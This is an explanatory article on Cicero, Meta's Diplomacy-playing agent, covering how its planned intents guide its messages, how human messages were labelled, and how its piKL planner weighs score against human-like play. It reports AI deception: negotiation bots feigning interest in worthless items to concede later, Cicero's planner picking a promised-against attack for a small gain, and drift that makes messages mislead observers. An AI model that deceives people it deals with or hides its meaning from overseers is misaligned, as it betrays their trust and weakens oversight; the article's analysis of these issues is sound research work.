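# Planned intents and readable messages in Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing agent

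## Diplomacy, Cicero and the problem of readable communication

Cicero, built by researchers at Meta, is an AI agent that plays the board game Diplomacy against people and negotiates with them in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) presented it as the first agent to reach human-level performance in the game. Cicero first chose moves for itself and for the player it was addressing, and a language model then wrote a message based on those moves. An observer with access to the planned moves could therefore see part of what the message was for, whereas a language model that replies directly from the conversation leaves no record of planned moves.

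### The game

Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy in the 1950s. Meta has likened it to a cross between the board game Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*. Seven players represent the European powers before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres. Each centre supports one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Outright wins are uncommon, and most games end by agreement or on a fixed date, after which a scoring formula divides the points.

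Each turn begins with private negotiation, which in Cicero's games is always between two players. Promises are not binding. Each player then secretly writes an order, or instruction, for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at once. The full set of orders a player gives in a turn is called that player's action.

Players write orders in a short notation. A MUN - BUR sends the army (A) in Munich (MUN) to Burgundy (BUR); an order for a fleet starts with F instead. France can help this German army by ordering A PAR S A MUN - BUR, which has the army in Paris support (S) the German army's move to Burgundy.

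Talk is valuable in Diplomacy because players need each other's support. All units are equally strong, so one unit cannot dislodge another by itself, and when two equal forces try to enter the same region, neither gets in. A supporting unit gives up its own move to add its strength to another's, so two units together can dislodge a lone defender. *The Rules of Diplomacy* (Wizards of the Coast, 2008) lets a player support any unit, including a rival's. Each power starts with only three or four units, so the extra strength often has to come from a neighbour. The neighbour needs to know the exact move, because support for a move to Burgundy is wasted if the army goes somewhere else.

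Lying is legal and common in Diplomacy. In one of the rulebook's examples, Russia promises Germany that it will move its army out of Prussia, then orders the army to stay. This blocks the German army that was to move in from Berlin and the German fleet behind it. However, habitual liars run out of allies, as Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules* warns new players. The game is also attractive for research because orders are revealed soon after players make promises about their moves, so anyone can compare the two.

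### How self-play pulls language away from people

Many well-known game-playing programs learned by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. Such a program learns a policy, which is a probability distribution over the actions a player might take in a given position. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess or Go, suitable self-play algorithms with enough computing power are mathematically guaranteed to arrive at a policy that no opponent can beat on average, provided the game is balanced. They can do this without information about how people play.

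Cooperation removes that guarantee. Partners can coordinate using many different conventions, and people use only a few of them. Language is the clearest example. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues wrote in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that an agent learning from scratch in a cooperative game with a free channel for messages "would almost certainly not converge to using English". Any code shared by both copies of the agent earns the same score.

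Early work on negotiation showed that starting from human language does not fully solve the problem. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided a set of books, hats and balls, neither knowing what the items were worth to the other. They used these dialogues to train a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next word given the words before it, and writes by drawing on those probabilities. They then had the model bargain with a copy of itself and adjusted it towards higher scores. When they updated both copies, the pair diverged from human language. They therefore froze one copy as a stand-in for a human partner, and after every four updates for score they made one update on the human dialogues.

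Some divergence remained. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real human messages, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on dialogues held back from training. Lewis and colleagues noted that this might reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English, and people could still converse with all the versions. Some bots also hid their purpose behind clear English, a problem unrelated to drift. They feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could "concede" it later.

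*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a game small enough to solve on paper, which makes it easy to see why the meanings of messages can drift. One agent, the instructor, sees either a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The other agent, the executor, reads the message and pushes a button. The correct button is red for a triangle and blue for a square. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, not on the message, so the agents can earn a perfect score whether "push red" means red or blue.

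Whether the pair ends up using English or the inverted code depends on where it starts. Let p be the probability that the instructor sends the message that is correct in English, and q the probability that the executor does what the message means in English. Training on the joint reward raises q when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below, and q affects p in the same way. Jacob and colleagues proved that the pair ends up with the inverted code whenever p + q starts below 1. For example, if q starts at 0.6 and p at 0.3, the sum is 0.9, so training drives both to zero and the pair learns to play perfectly using "red" to mean blue.

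They found a milder form of the same effect in a real-time strategy game, where an instructor issued commands in English and an executor controlled the units. The instructor could only choose among 500 sentences written by people, so the grammar could not degrade. Joint training on wins and losses raised the pair's win rate against scripted opponents from 30.3% to 65.7%, but the executor now sometimes built units other than the ones named in the command. The meaning of "swordman" shifted the most, apparently because spearmen were slightly stronger and building them instead helped the pair win. When the researchers trained one executor with several instructors, each playing under different rules, their measure of mismatched units fell by about a third, from 2.98 to 1.98. This kind of drift is arguably worse than gibberish for someone trying to read an agent's messages, because the messages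 still look normal.

Conventions cause trouble even when players exchange no messages. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play on a form of Diplomacy without conversation. In a two-player variant it beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a statistical correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, scored 11.0%, where equally good players would average 14.3%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Two DORA agents from separate training runs also failed to cooperate, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% when each played with six copies of the other. A likely explanation is that support orders must match the partner's move exactly, so an agent that wrongly predicts its neighbours' moves gets no benefit from them.

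Drift is still a problem in 2026, now in the reasoning text that language models write before they answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) examined training that rewards only a correct final answer. They proved that such training permits unlimited drift, whereas training on example texts keeps drift below a fixed bound. As with the red and blue buttons, the reward does not depend on the words used along the way. In their experiments, drift appeared when a task required behaviour that the original model could not produce.

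Sullivan and Koller also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because their measure counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning, so a model can "drift" simply by answering better than people do. They also did not establish how much a practical cap would lower that reward. The concern about private codes extends to groups of agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, lists negotiation and debate among the current uses of self-play and treats invented codes between language-model agents as usually undesirable.

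### Cicero's design and its league result

Meta's researchers kept both Cicero's messages and its moves close to human behaviour. They trained its language model to predict the messages in 40,408 human games from webDiplomacy, about 12.9 million messages, and did not train it on the game score, so its training lacked the pressure that had distorted the negotiation bots' language. For the moves, they used self-play without conversation and with a penalty for straying too far from what people would do (this method, piKL, is part of the planner). A closely related penalty had already worked in Diplomacy without messages. Two months before the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues reported a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, in which two versions of an agent called Diplodocus had the two highest average scores among all players with more than two games.

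Cicero's planner, its strategic reasoning module, uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what the other players will do, and chooses Cicero's own action. The intent consists of that action, an action for the recipient and a short forecast of later moves. The dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, drafts a message based on the intent, the board and the conversation. For example, if the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Filters then reject drafts that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or seem likely to hurt Cicero's position. The planner runs again every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn Cicero plays the action from its latest plan.

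Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league on webDiplomacy. It sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 a game. Negotiations lasted five minutes a turn, and games stopped at the end of the in-game year 1908. A player's score was the square of its number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. A player with 10 centres, against rivals with 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0, would score 100/238, or 42%.

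Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played five or more. Comparing the means slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100% and every point Cicero gains lowers its opponents' average. Cicero scored about 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player would get, which is still a strong result over 40 games.

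The other players in those games did not know they were playing a program. No message during play suggested that anyone had noticed, although one player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in a chat after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues attributed the lack of detection partly to time pressure and partly to the fact that people make similar mistakes. They expected slower formats, with more detailed negotiation, to be harder. The league result is good evidence that people could work with Cicero's English in fast games, but much weaker evidence that any particular message reflected the plan behind it, because a player can do well with messages that are merely plausible.

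### What "interpretable by design" means

Researchers usually investigate what a network is doing after it has been trained. They record its internal activity, look for patterns that go with some concept, and test whether altering those patterns alters the output. The result is a hypothesis about a system whose builders never meant it to be read. Here, a system is called interpretable by design when its builders place a part that people can read in the path that produces the message. Cicero's intent is such a part. The dialogue model receives the intent as input before writing anything, so the intent cannot be an explanation that the system made up later.

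The readable record of Cicero's intents was a by-product of the effort to make the agent play well. The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) gives two motives for using planned actions as intents. The planner could pick proposals that would benefit both the sender and the recipient, and the dialogue model no longer had to work out which moves were legal or sensible. The paper also places Cicero in a long line of dialogue systems that separate the choice of what to say from the wording.

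An intent written as game orders may nonetheless be a more stable record than plain English would have been. Jacob and colleagues saw natural-language commands as a promising "interpretable interface between planning and control", but their experiments showed the commands changing meaning under training. An order such as A MUN - BUR can't change meaning in that way, because the rules of the game fix what it does. Cicero's side of the intent is also the action it will play unless the plan changes. A mismatch can therefore arise only later, between the orders and the English message, or between the plan at the time of the message and the plan at the end of the turn. However, order notation has a narrow vocabulary, which can express a move to Burgundy but not a question or a reason.

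How much an observer gains from reading Cicero's intents depends on how closely its messages followed them, since a readable input is of little use if the dialogue model can ignore it. It also depends on whether the method generalises to agents whose plans are not short lists of legal moves.

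## What an intent is and how human messages were labelled with one

For Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues defined the intent of a message as the actions that its sender and recipient would most likely take if neither wrote anything more after it arrived. These actions cover the current turn through the next turn in which units move.

The researchers wanted to capture the purpose of a message, and they approximated it with the message's expected effect on the players' orders, not with the speaker's thoughts. This is practical because records of past games show which orders tend to follow which messages, but not what a player had in mind. It also means that half of each intent describes the recipient's orders, which the speaker does not control. If England asks Germany to attack France, the most important part of the intent is what Germany does.

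During play, the planner supplied the intent. To learn what messages with a given intent look like, the dialogue model first needed training on human messages paired with intents. The webDiplomacy records contained messages and orders but not the purpose of each message, so Bakhtin and colleagues had to infer an intent for each one. The labels had to fit the wording closely, because a dialogue model trained on labels that bore little relation to the messages would have learned to ignore them, leaving the planner with no control over what Cicero wrote.

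### Why the moves actually played make a poor label

The simplest label would be the orders that the two players went on to give that turn, but those orders can contradict the message when the sender is lying. Suppose Germany assures France that its army in Munich will stay where it is, then orders A MUN - BUR. The label would pair a reassuring message with an attack. A dialogue model trained on enough of these pairs would learn to lie as people do, by writing reassuring messages whenever the plan called for an attack.

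A different problem arises when later messages change the plan. In one of the paper's illustrations, England asks whether France wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French unit in Belgium. France answers that the unit is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support it there. If both keep to this, their final orders move the French unit to Holland with English support. Those orders match England's last message but not its opening question, which was about helping the unit stay in Belgium. Labelling the question with the final orders would link it to a plan that nobody had mentioned yet.

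### How the intent model learned to predict orders

The team labelled messages with predicted orders instead of the orders players actually gave. The intent model, a language model trained on human games, takes the board, the recent orders and the conversation as input and generates the orders a player is likely to give. Its output is in ordinary order notation and sometimes covers several turns in a row. In a sample for Italy, two armies hold in autumn 1901 while a fleet moves from the Ionian Sea to Tunis. Italy then builds a fleet in Naples over the winter and gives orders to all four units in spring 1902.

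Lying is only partly a problem for the intent model. Although the model learned from the orders that players really gave, it predicts the orders that usually follow a conversation of that kind. If most players who promise to hold Munich do hold it, the model will tend to predict a hold even for the game in which Germany attacked.

Lies still make the predictions less reliable, because each one in the training data weakens the link between promises and orders. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore removed the turns in which someone had probably lied, and trained the intent model on the remaining "truthful" subset. They found these turns through the tendency of victims to complain, without using a collection of known lies. A betrayed player may open the next turn with a reproach such as "you lied to me last turn", so if a turn made such a reproach likely, it probably contained a lie.

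To turn this idea into a number, the team took a dialogue model trained without intents and a set M of possible reproaches. For each pair of players i and j, the model gave the probability that i would send j each of those messages at the start of the next turn, given the conversation and the board that resulted. The lie score L of a turn is the largest total for any pair:

L = max over i, j of Σ P(i sends m to j), summed over the messages m in M

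In an invented example, M contains two reproaches. After one turn, the model gives France a 4% chance of sending Germany the first and a 2% chance of sending the second, and no other pair has a total above 1%, so the turn's lie score is 0.06. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

The lie score takes account of what happened on the board after a message was sent. This matters because people are poor at spotting lies as they happen. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, asked Diplomacy players to mark lies during the game, both in the messages they sent and in those they received. The players admitted to 45 lies to other humans. The recipients, who had to judge each message before seeing the orders, correctly identified five.

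A reproach is an imperfect sign of a lie. Players may not complain about a lie that didn't hurt them, and they may reproach an honest player who changed plans late. The 5% cut-off was also a choice, not an estimate of how often people lie. Because the score depends on the worst pair, a single suspected lie can also remove honest conversations between other players in the same turn.

The team used the truthful subset to train the intent model, which labelled the data and took no part in play. They trained the dialogue model on all the human messages except a small validation set, so its training data included the lies. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) mistakenly list the subset among Meta's efforts to make Cicero honest and write that the company trained Cicero itself on it.

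The subset could still affect Cicero's honesty indirectly. It made the intent model more likely to label a false promise to hold Munich as A MUN H, the order to hold, and a dialogue model trained on that label learns to connect the promise with a plan to hold. This gives some protection against learning to lie, but less than one would expect from training on honest messages alone.

### From a message to its label

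Bakhtin and colleagues give "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" as an example of a message to label. Suppose England sent it to Germany. In the real game, Germany might have refused, or agreed and later changed its mind.

The procedure gives the intent model the conversation only up to and including the question, so a later change of plan cannot affect the label. However, Germany has not yet answered at this point. If the conversation suggests that Germany will refuse, the model will predict that the army stays in Munich, and the label will not reflect England's request.

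The team therefore added two invented messages right after the question, one from each player to the other, both reading "I've entered those orders." The model then predicts orders as though the two players had reached an agreement.

Meta's announcement of the agent, *CICERO* (2022), describes a weakness that this trick exploits. A model that only imitates people can be deceived by a player who writes as though a deal already existed, for instance by saying they are glad the other side has agreed to leave Paris. In human games, such messages appear only after real agreements, so the model may leave Paris even when that is a blunder. Cicero's planner had to guard against this tendency during play, but the tendency was useful for labelling, because two short messages were enough to make the model treat a proposal as accepted.

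The intent model also predicts the two players' orders from different histories. It predicts the orders of England, the sender, from all of England's conversations up to the question, but predicts Germany's orders only from the messages between Germany and England. If Germany has promised Italy that the Munich army will stay at home, that promise is not in the model's input. The model predicts as though Germany were coordinating with England alone, so the German half of the label is closer to England's request than to the likely result of all Germany's deals.

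If the procedure works, the predicted action for Germany includes A MUN - BUR and an order for each of Germany's other units. The German half of the label might read A MUN - BUR, A BER - KIE, F KIE - DEN, although England asked only about Munich. The team labelled every message in the training data using the same procedure with a version of the model that also predicted later turns.

### The test on 194 messages

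To check the labels, the researchers wrote out by hand the orders expressed in 194 messages and counted how often the predicted actions contained those orders. For the question about Munich, a prediction passes if it contains A MUN - BUR. The team added its improvements one at a time, and the score rose with each.

| Version of the intent model | Predictions containing the hand-labelled orders | Approximate number out of 194 |
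|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77% | 149 |
| Plus a starting network already trained to write Diplomacy messages | 87% | 169 |
| Plus invented agreement messages | 93% | 180 |
| Plus training on the truthful subset only | 97% | 188 |

Failures fell from about 45 messages to about six. The largest gain came from changing the starting network, presumably because a network that can write Diplomacy messages already handles players' abbreviations and habits of speech. The gain from the truthful subset was about eight messages, which is weak evidence that the lie score is useful. The sample is also small, so the final result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 93% and 99%.

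The test checks that the right orders are present and does not penalize extra ones. In a training example from the supplementary materials, Turkey asks Austria for support into the Ionian Sea, explaining that it cannot have Italy in the Aegean. The message expresses two orders: the Turkish fleet's move from the Aegean to the Ionian Sea, and support from an Austrian unit, listed in the label as the fleet in Greece. But the label contains nine orders for the current turn, and 20 once later turns are included.

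Some of the extra orders in that label, such as an Austrian army's move from Serbia to Rumania, reflect earlier messages between the two players. Others have no visible source in the conversation. The forecast for the following spring also repeats the Turkish fleet's move from the Aegean to the Ionian Sea, which makes sense only if the first attempt fails. The label doesn't mark which two orders the message was about, so someone who saw the label without the message could not pick them out.

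The test also left out messages that express no orders, which are common. Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators record the game-related meaning of 8,878 utterances from human games. About half of them, 4,412, expressed no intended move, such as "Lemme think about your idea". Another 3,306 lacked some detail, such as where a unit was starting from, and 562 were agreements that did not specify what was agreed to. The remaining 598 contained full information.

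When a message is incomplete, predicted orders have an advantage over a transcription of the words. The intent model uses the board position, so it can fill in that the supporting unit must be the fleet in Greece. But it also predicts full actions for both players when a message contains no move. Those orders may depend almost entirely on the board and the earlier conversation, and the 97% result does not measure how well they reflect the message.

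### How the labels depart from the definition

An intent is defined as what the two players would most likely do after the message. The labelling procedure is meant to produce something closer to what they would do if the sender were honest and both had agreed. This difference matters most when the players' interests conflict. If Germany falsely promises to hold Munich, its most likely order may well be an attack, but the procedure is meant to produce the label A MUN H. If England makes a request that Germany is sure to refuse, the label is still meant to show Germany complying.

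These departures made sense for training, because labels that follow a message's wording teach the dialogue model to write what it is given. But they give "intent" two meanings. The intent of a human message is roughly the plan it conveys, whether or not the sender means to carry it out, while the intent of a Cicero message includes the action Cicero will play unless the plan changes. The labels on the human games are therefore poor evidence of what those players privately planned. Anyone using them to study human deception would miss many of the lies, because the labelling procedure removed them.

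Wongkamjan and colleagues ran games that mixed people with copies of Cicero, and asked the human players to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation. They collected 1,328 of these plans. This is a more direct record of what a player had in mind at that moment, but it does not give each message its own intent, and the method could not have labelled millions of messages from games that had already finished.

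### The richer intents that Meta rejected

During development, Bakhtin and colleagues considered intents that would also specify the tone of a message, moves by players outside the conversation, or a subset of the orders for the message to focus on. Specifying a subset would have made Cicero's records much easier to read, because readers could have seen which of the 20 orders in a case like Turkey's the message was meant to discuss.

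The team gave three reasons for not using richer intents. The first was that they are harder to label on human messages. Game records contain the orders that players gave, so a model can learn to predict orders from a vast number of known answers, but the records have no such answers for the tone of a message.

Richer intents are also harder for the planner to choose. The planner compares actions by their expected score, and the model that estimates those scores takes only the board and the history of moves as input. It therefore can't predict whether a warm message would lead to a higher score than a curt one.

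The remaining concern was that richer intents might give the dialogue model inputs unlike any in its training data, which would make its output less reliable. Each added feature multiplies the possible combinations, and human players may never have written, for example, an apologetic message that announces an attack and discusses a third player's fleet.

The objection about labelling has weakened since 2022. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to judge whether a message used each of eight tactics. The tactics include building rapport, reassuring the recipient, giving reasons and sharing information about a third player's moves, so they cover some of what Meta left out. On 128 messages, the models on average agreed moderately with three experts, and did better than crowd workers. The researchers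 then used the best model to label messages from webDiplomacy games.

The model and the experts had high agreement on apologies and compliments, but both tactics are rare, so much of that agreement comes from marking them as absent. The labels are also coarse, recording that a message shares information about another player but not which move it describes. Meta's team could probably label tone at scale today, though the labels would be noisier than those for orders were.

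Choosing a tone remains difficult. Li and colleagues found that players who built more rapport tended to gain more supply centres in the same year (a correlation of 0.20), as did players who offered more reassurance (0.15). When the researchers controlled for the other tactics and for how much each player wrote, rapport was still positively associated with gains, but reassurance was negatively associated with them. A planner would need an estimate of a reassuring message's effect, and these results can't provide one because the association changes sign.

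Newer agents can also write down their own intents. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any language model play the game. After negotiating, each model summarises its agreements, lists the moves it agreed to and states whether it intends to carry them out. It also records its goals and its relations with the other players, which Cicero's intents cannot express. But the model writes this summary after sending its messages, so the summary, unlike Cicero's intents, cannot have guided their wording.

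## How the planner chose an intent

To label human games, Meta's team inferred intents from messages. During play, Cicero had to choose an intent first, because its dialogue model needed one to write a message. Each planning cycle began with a short list of possible actions for each player and ended with one action for Cicero, one for the message's recipient and a forecast of later turns.

### Cutting millions of actions down to 35

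A unit has about 26 legal orders on average, so a player with five units can choose among nearly 12 million actions. The planner compared only about 35 for each player. It chose these using the anchor policy, a prediction of what a person would do.

The anchor policy came from a language model trained on human games. Like the intent model, this model took the board, the recent orders and the conversation as input and generated orders. It predicted the orders of all seven players from the viewpoint of one of them, because Cicero could see only the conversations it took part in. During play, its input contained no invented agreement messages, so the model could predict that a player would ignore a request.

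According to the *Supplementary Materials*, the planner began its list by sampling 30 actions per player from the anchor policy. Because this policy was slow and tended to miss strong moves that people rarely play, the planner drew up to 1,024 more actions from a much faster policy that Meta had trained by self-play, which took no messages as input. The anchor policy then scored the 30 actions that the faster policy rated most likely. Of the resulting 60, the planner kept the 35 with the highest anchor probability. When preparing a message, it also added one action each for Cicero and the recipient from the imitation intent model, so that at least one option would suit the conversation.

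The conversation thus affected the plan before the planner compared scores. If a player's messages made a strong move look very unlikely, that move could drop off the list, and the planner would not consider it.

### How piKL weighs score against human habit

The anchor policy is a poor guide by itself, because a model that copies people also copies their mistakes and can be fooled by false claims about agreements. Looking only for the highest score is no better, since people do not play like programs trained against themselves. The planning algorithm piKL combines the two. It treats each player as someone who wants a high score but departs from the anchor policy only when the gain is large enough:

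U = u(π) − λ × KL(π, τ)

Here π is the player's policy, τ is the anchor policy and u(π) is the expected final score from playing π, given what the other players do. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when π and τ are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to actions that are unlikely under τ. The anchor strength λ sets the size of the penalty.

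If the other players' policies are held fixed, the policy with the highest U has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Q(a) is the expected score of action a, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. An action's probability is its anchor probability multiplied by a factor that rises with its expected score.

Suppose England can either support Cicero or attack it. The anchor policy assigns a probability of 0.6 to support and 0.4 to attack, and England's expected score is 0.15 if it supports and 0.17 if it attacks. The odds of attack against support are (0.4 / 0.6) × exp(0.02 / λ). With λ at 0.01, the exponential is about 7.4 and the odds are 4.9 to 1, so piKL predicts an attack with a probability of about 83%. With λ at 0.3, the exponential is about 1.07 and the probability of an attack is about 42%, close to the anchor's 40%.

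The 83% policy has a U of 0.1627. Always attacking has a higher expected score, but its larger penalty lowers its U to 0.1608. Copying the anchor policy avoids the penalty, but its U is 0.158.

In a real game, England's and France's best actions depend on each other, so piKL cannot treat the other players' policies as fixed and instead works in rounds. In each round, it computes a new policy for each player against the others' current policies, then averages it with the policies from earlier rounds. Cicero's planner ran 256 rounds for each opponent.

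### Evidence that people play this way

Jacob, Wu and colleagues introduced piKL in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) and tested the idea behind it in several games. In chess, they started with a program that imitates players of a particular strength and correctly predicts 53.2% of their moves. Adding a search biased towards the program's own predictions raised this to 54.3%. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. Some versions won more than 90% of their games against the original imitation model while predicting human moves better than it did.

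The chess and Go programs used a different search algorithm that also favoured human-like moves. For Diplomacy without messages, Jacob and colleagues used piKL itself. It predicted human actions as accurately as imitation did, or slightly more so, and played considerably better. Its main benefit was therefore stronger play that still resembled a human's. None of these tests involved conversation, so they can't show whether piKL strikes the right balance between human-like and strong play after a promise or a threat.

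### Allowing for different kinds of player

A single value of λ implies that every player follows ordinary human play equally closely. Bakhtin and colleagues relaxed this assumption in Diplodocus, their earlier agent for Diplomacy without messages. Their variant, distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL), draws λ from a range of values. Each value can be read as a type of player, with higher-λ players acting more as people usually do and focusing less on getting the best score.

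Cicero used six equally likely values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before. In the example above, the predicted chance of an English attack ranges from almost 100% for the lowest value to 42% for the highest. With the expected scores held fixed, the average is about 71%. Cicero would have to choose an action that did reasonably well both against an England that keeps to its usual habits and against one that takes any advantage it can get.

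Tests of Diplodocus give some support for this mixture. The researchers compared Diplodocus with BRBot, which they had trained to do as well as possible against players who only follow the imitation policy. In games among a varied group of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%. Against people, the Diplodocus versions scored 27% and 26%, and BRBot scored 23%, with a standard error of four points on each score. Modelling several types therefore gave a clear advantage among programs, but it is uncertain whether it helps against people.

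The planner also adjusted λ to the position. When the estimated scores varied widely from one possible continuation to another, it raised all six values of λ, because the team had informally observed that people in such positions seemed less sensitive to small differences. If the spread was twice the usual size, λ roughly doubled. On the first turn, the planner multiplied the values by ten so that Cicero would predict, and play, the variety of openings seen in human games.

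Bakhtin and colleagues proved that DiL-piKL settles on a single equilibrium in two-player games where one side gains exactly what the other loses. Diplomacy has seven players, and two of them can both gain at a third's expense. The proof therefore doesn't cover Diplomacy, and the case for using the method in Cicero rests on how well it worked in practice.

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used piKL to estimate the values of actions in recorded games, then trained a language model to favour the better ones. The resulting agent outperformed Cicero in Diplomacy without messages, using an estimated 1.5% as much training data. It picks orders one unit at a time and, unlike Cicero, does not need to run piKL during a game. This saves computing but removes the explicit comparison of whole actions that makes Cicero's choices traceable.

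### Predicting players who talk in private

Earlier agents that played Diplomacy without messages ran the planning algorithm for all seven players at once. When conversations are private, this would base players' plans on information they do not have. If Cicero, playing Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France should not be able to adjust its plans in response.

Cicero therefore ran DiL-piKL separately with each opponent. To predict England's actions, it used an anchor policy based on the board and the messages the two had exchanged. In each round, the planner drew a value of λ and an action for both players. Given those two actions, the fast self-play policy then chose actions for the other five players. The planner applied all the orders to the board, and a value model estimated each player's final score from the resulting position.

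Cicero's half of this calculation also reflects its conversation with England. Meta describes this half as a prediction of what other players think Cicero will do. If Cicero has secretly agreed with Germany to attack England, the England run should not include that agreement among the things England knows.

The six runs produce separate predictions, but the players' actions are often linked. In one example from the supplement, Germany may have privately agreed to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich. The destination is hidden from Cicero, but its predictions should have both players choosing the same one.

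Suppose Cicero gives each destination a 50% chance for each player. If it treats the choices as independent, France and Germany will appear to choose different places half the time. To correct this, the planner drew 1,000 combinations of actions from its separate predictions and gave each one a weight. The weight was the probability of the combination under the self-play policy, divided by what that probability would be if the players acted independently:

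weight = P(all the actions together) / product of P(each action separately)

If the self-play policy gives each matching combination a 45% chance and each mismatch 5%, each match gets a weight of 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8 and each mismatch a weight of 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. After weighting, France and Germany choose the same destination 90% of the time.

The self-play policy could capture these links without access to messages, because the human games used to guide its training contain the results of private agreements. It could reflect the fact that neighbours often coordinate, but not what two particular neighbours had said.

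Meta's team also accounted for these links between players' actions when training the value model. They used a variant called Correlated and Shared piKL, or CoShar piKL, which pulls the players' joint action towards combinations seen in human games instead of treating each player separately. With 35 options for each of seven players, there are more than 60 billion combinations, so running it in full was impractical and the team used an approximation.

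They then tested the value model in agents facing six imitation agents that coordinated their moves. The agent scored 55% with the new training method, compared with 47% with the method used for Diplodocus. When the other programs chose their actions independently, the new method scored 22% and the Diplodocus method 26%. Assuming that other players coordinate helped only when they did, which made the new model a sensible choice for games with conversation.

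### Choosing Cicero's own action

With a prediction for the other six players, the planner could choose Cicero's action. It picked the candidate with the highest value of

u(a) + λ × log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected score from action a against the other players' predicted actions, and log is the natural logarithm. The second term favours actions that a person would probably take after the same conversations. This term is the planner's only direct reward for consistency with what Cicero has said.

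The reward is small. Suppose the anchor policy rates action B 12 times as likely as action A. The planner still chooses A if A's expected score exceeds B's by more than 0.003 × log(12), or about 0.0075. That is about 5% of an average player's score of 0.143.

If six players finish with five supply centres each and the seventh with four, a player with five scores 0.151. Capturing one centre from another five-centre player would raise this to 0.214. The gain that outweighs a 12-to-1 preference for B is about an eighth of that increase.

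A promise changes the calculation only a little. Suppose Cicero has told England it will send support, and the anchor policy now gives support 99% and attack 1%. If an attack is worth 0.02 more to Cicero, the planner will still choose it, because the anchor policy's preference for support counts for only 0.003 × log(99), or about 0.014. The promise can prevent the attack by pushing it off the list of 35 candidates, but if both actions are on the list, a modest gain is enough for the planner to choose the attack.

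Bakhtin and colleagues explain that they wanted dialogue to influence Cicero's predictions of other players more than its own choice, so that Cicero could depart from typical human behaviour when that behaviour was a mistake. They had taken the same approach with Diplodocus, which assumed a range of λ values for other players and used a very low one for itself.

The low value makes sense for winning games, but it means the planner gives little weight to reputation. The value model did not take messages as input, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its dialogue might affect relationships over a whole game. If attacking England would make England refuse to cooperate for the next three years, the estimated score could reflect that effect only as far as it could be predicted from the board and the recent moves. Cicero's promise not to attack could not itself lower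 the estimate.

Conversation had a larger effect through u(a), the expected score of action a. A promise from England changes Cicero's prediction of England's moves, which can change the expected score of every action Cicero is considering. Cicero might keep an agreement because it predicts that England will keep its side, and cooperating then scores higher.

The planner passed this single action to the dialogue model as Cicero's half of the intent. It could have supplied a friendlier action to hide Cicero's plan, but the team wanted Cicero's messages to agree with its behaviour. As a result, a message might reveal an attack to its target, which the value filter was meant to prevent. The dialogue model also had few examples of hostile intents to learn from, since people rarely announce their attacks honestly.

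### Choosing the recipient's action

For the recipient's half of the intent, the planner looked for an action that the recipient might plausibly take and that would help Cicero. It considered only actions whose probability was at least a tenth of the top action's in both the piKL prediction and the imitation intent model. From these, it chose the one with the highest expected score for Cicero, assuming Cicero played its own intended action.

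The following invented example shows how the rule works when Cicero is writing to England.

| England's action | Probability under piKL | Probability under the imitation intent model | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in place | 50% | 60% | 0.16 |
| Support Cicero | 20% | 15% | 0.18 |
| Attack Cicero | 27% | 2% | 0.12 |
| Leave London undefended | 3% | 23% | 0.22 |

The cut-offs are 5% for piKL and 6% for the imitation intent model. Leaving London undefended would help Cicero most, but it fails the piKL test because England has little reason to do it. An attack is a real possibility, but it fails the imitation model's test because people in this position rarely send messages with that intent. The remaining options are staying in place and supporting Cicero. Support gives Cicero the higher score, so it goes into the intent, and the dialogue model would probably write a request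 for it.

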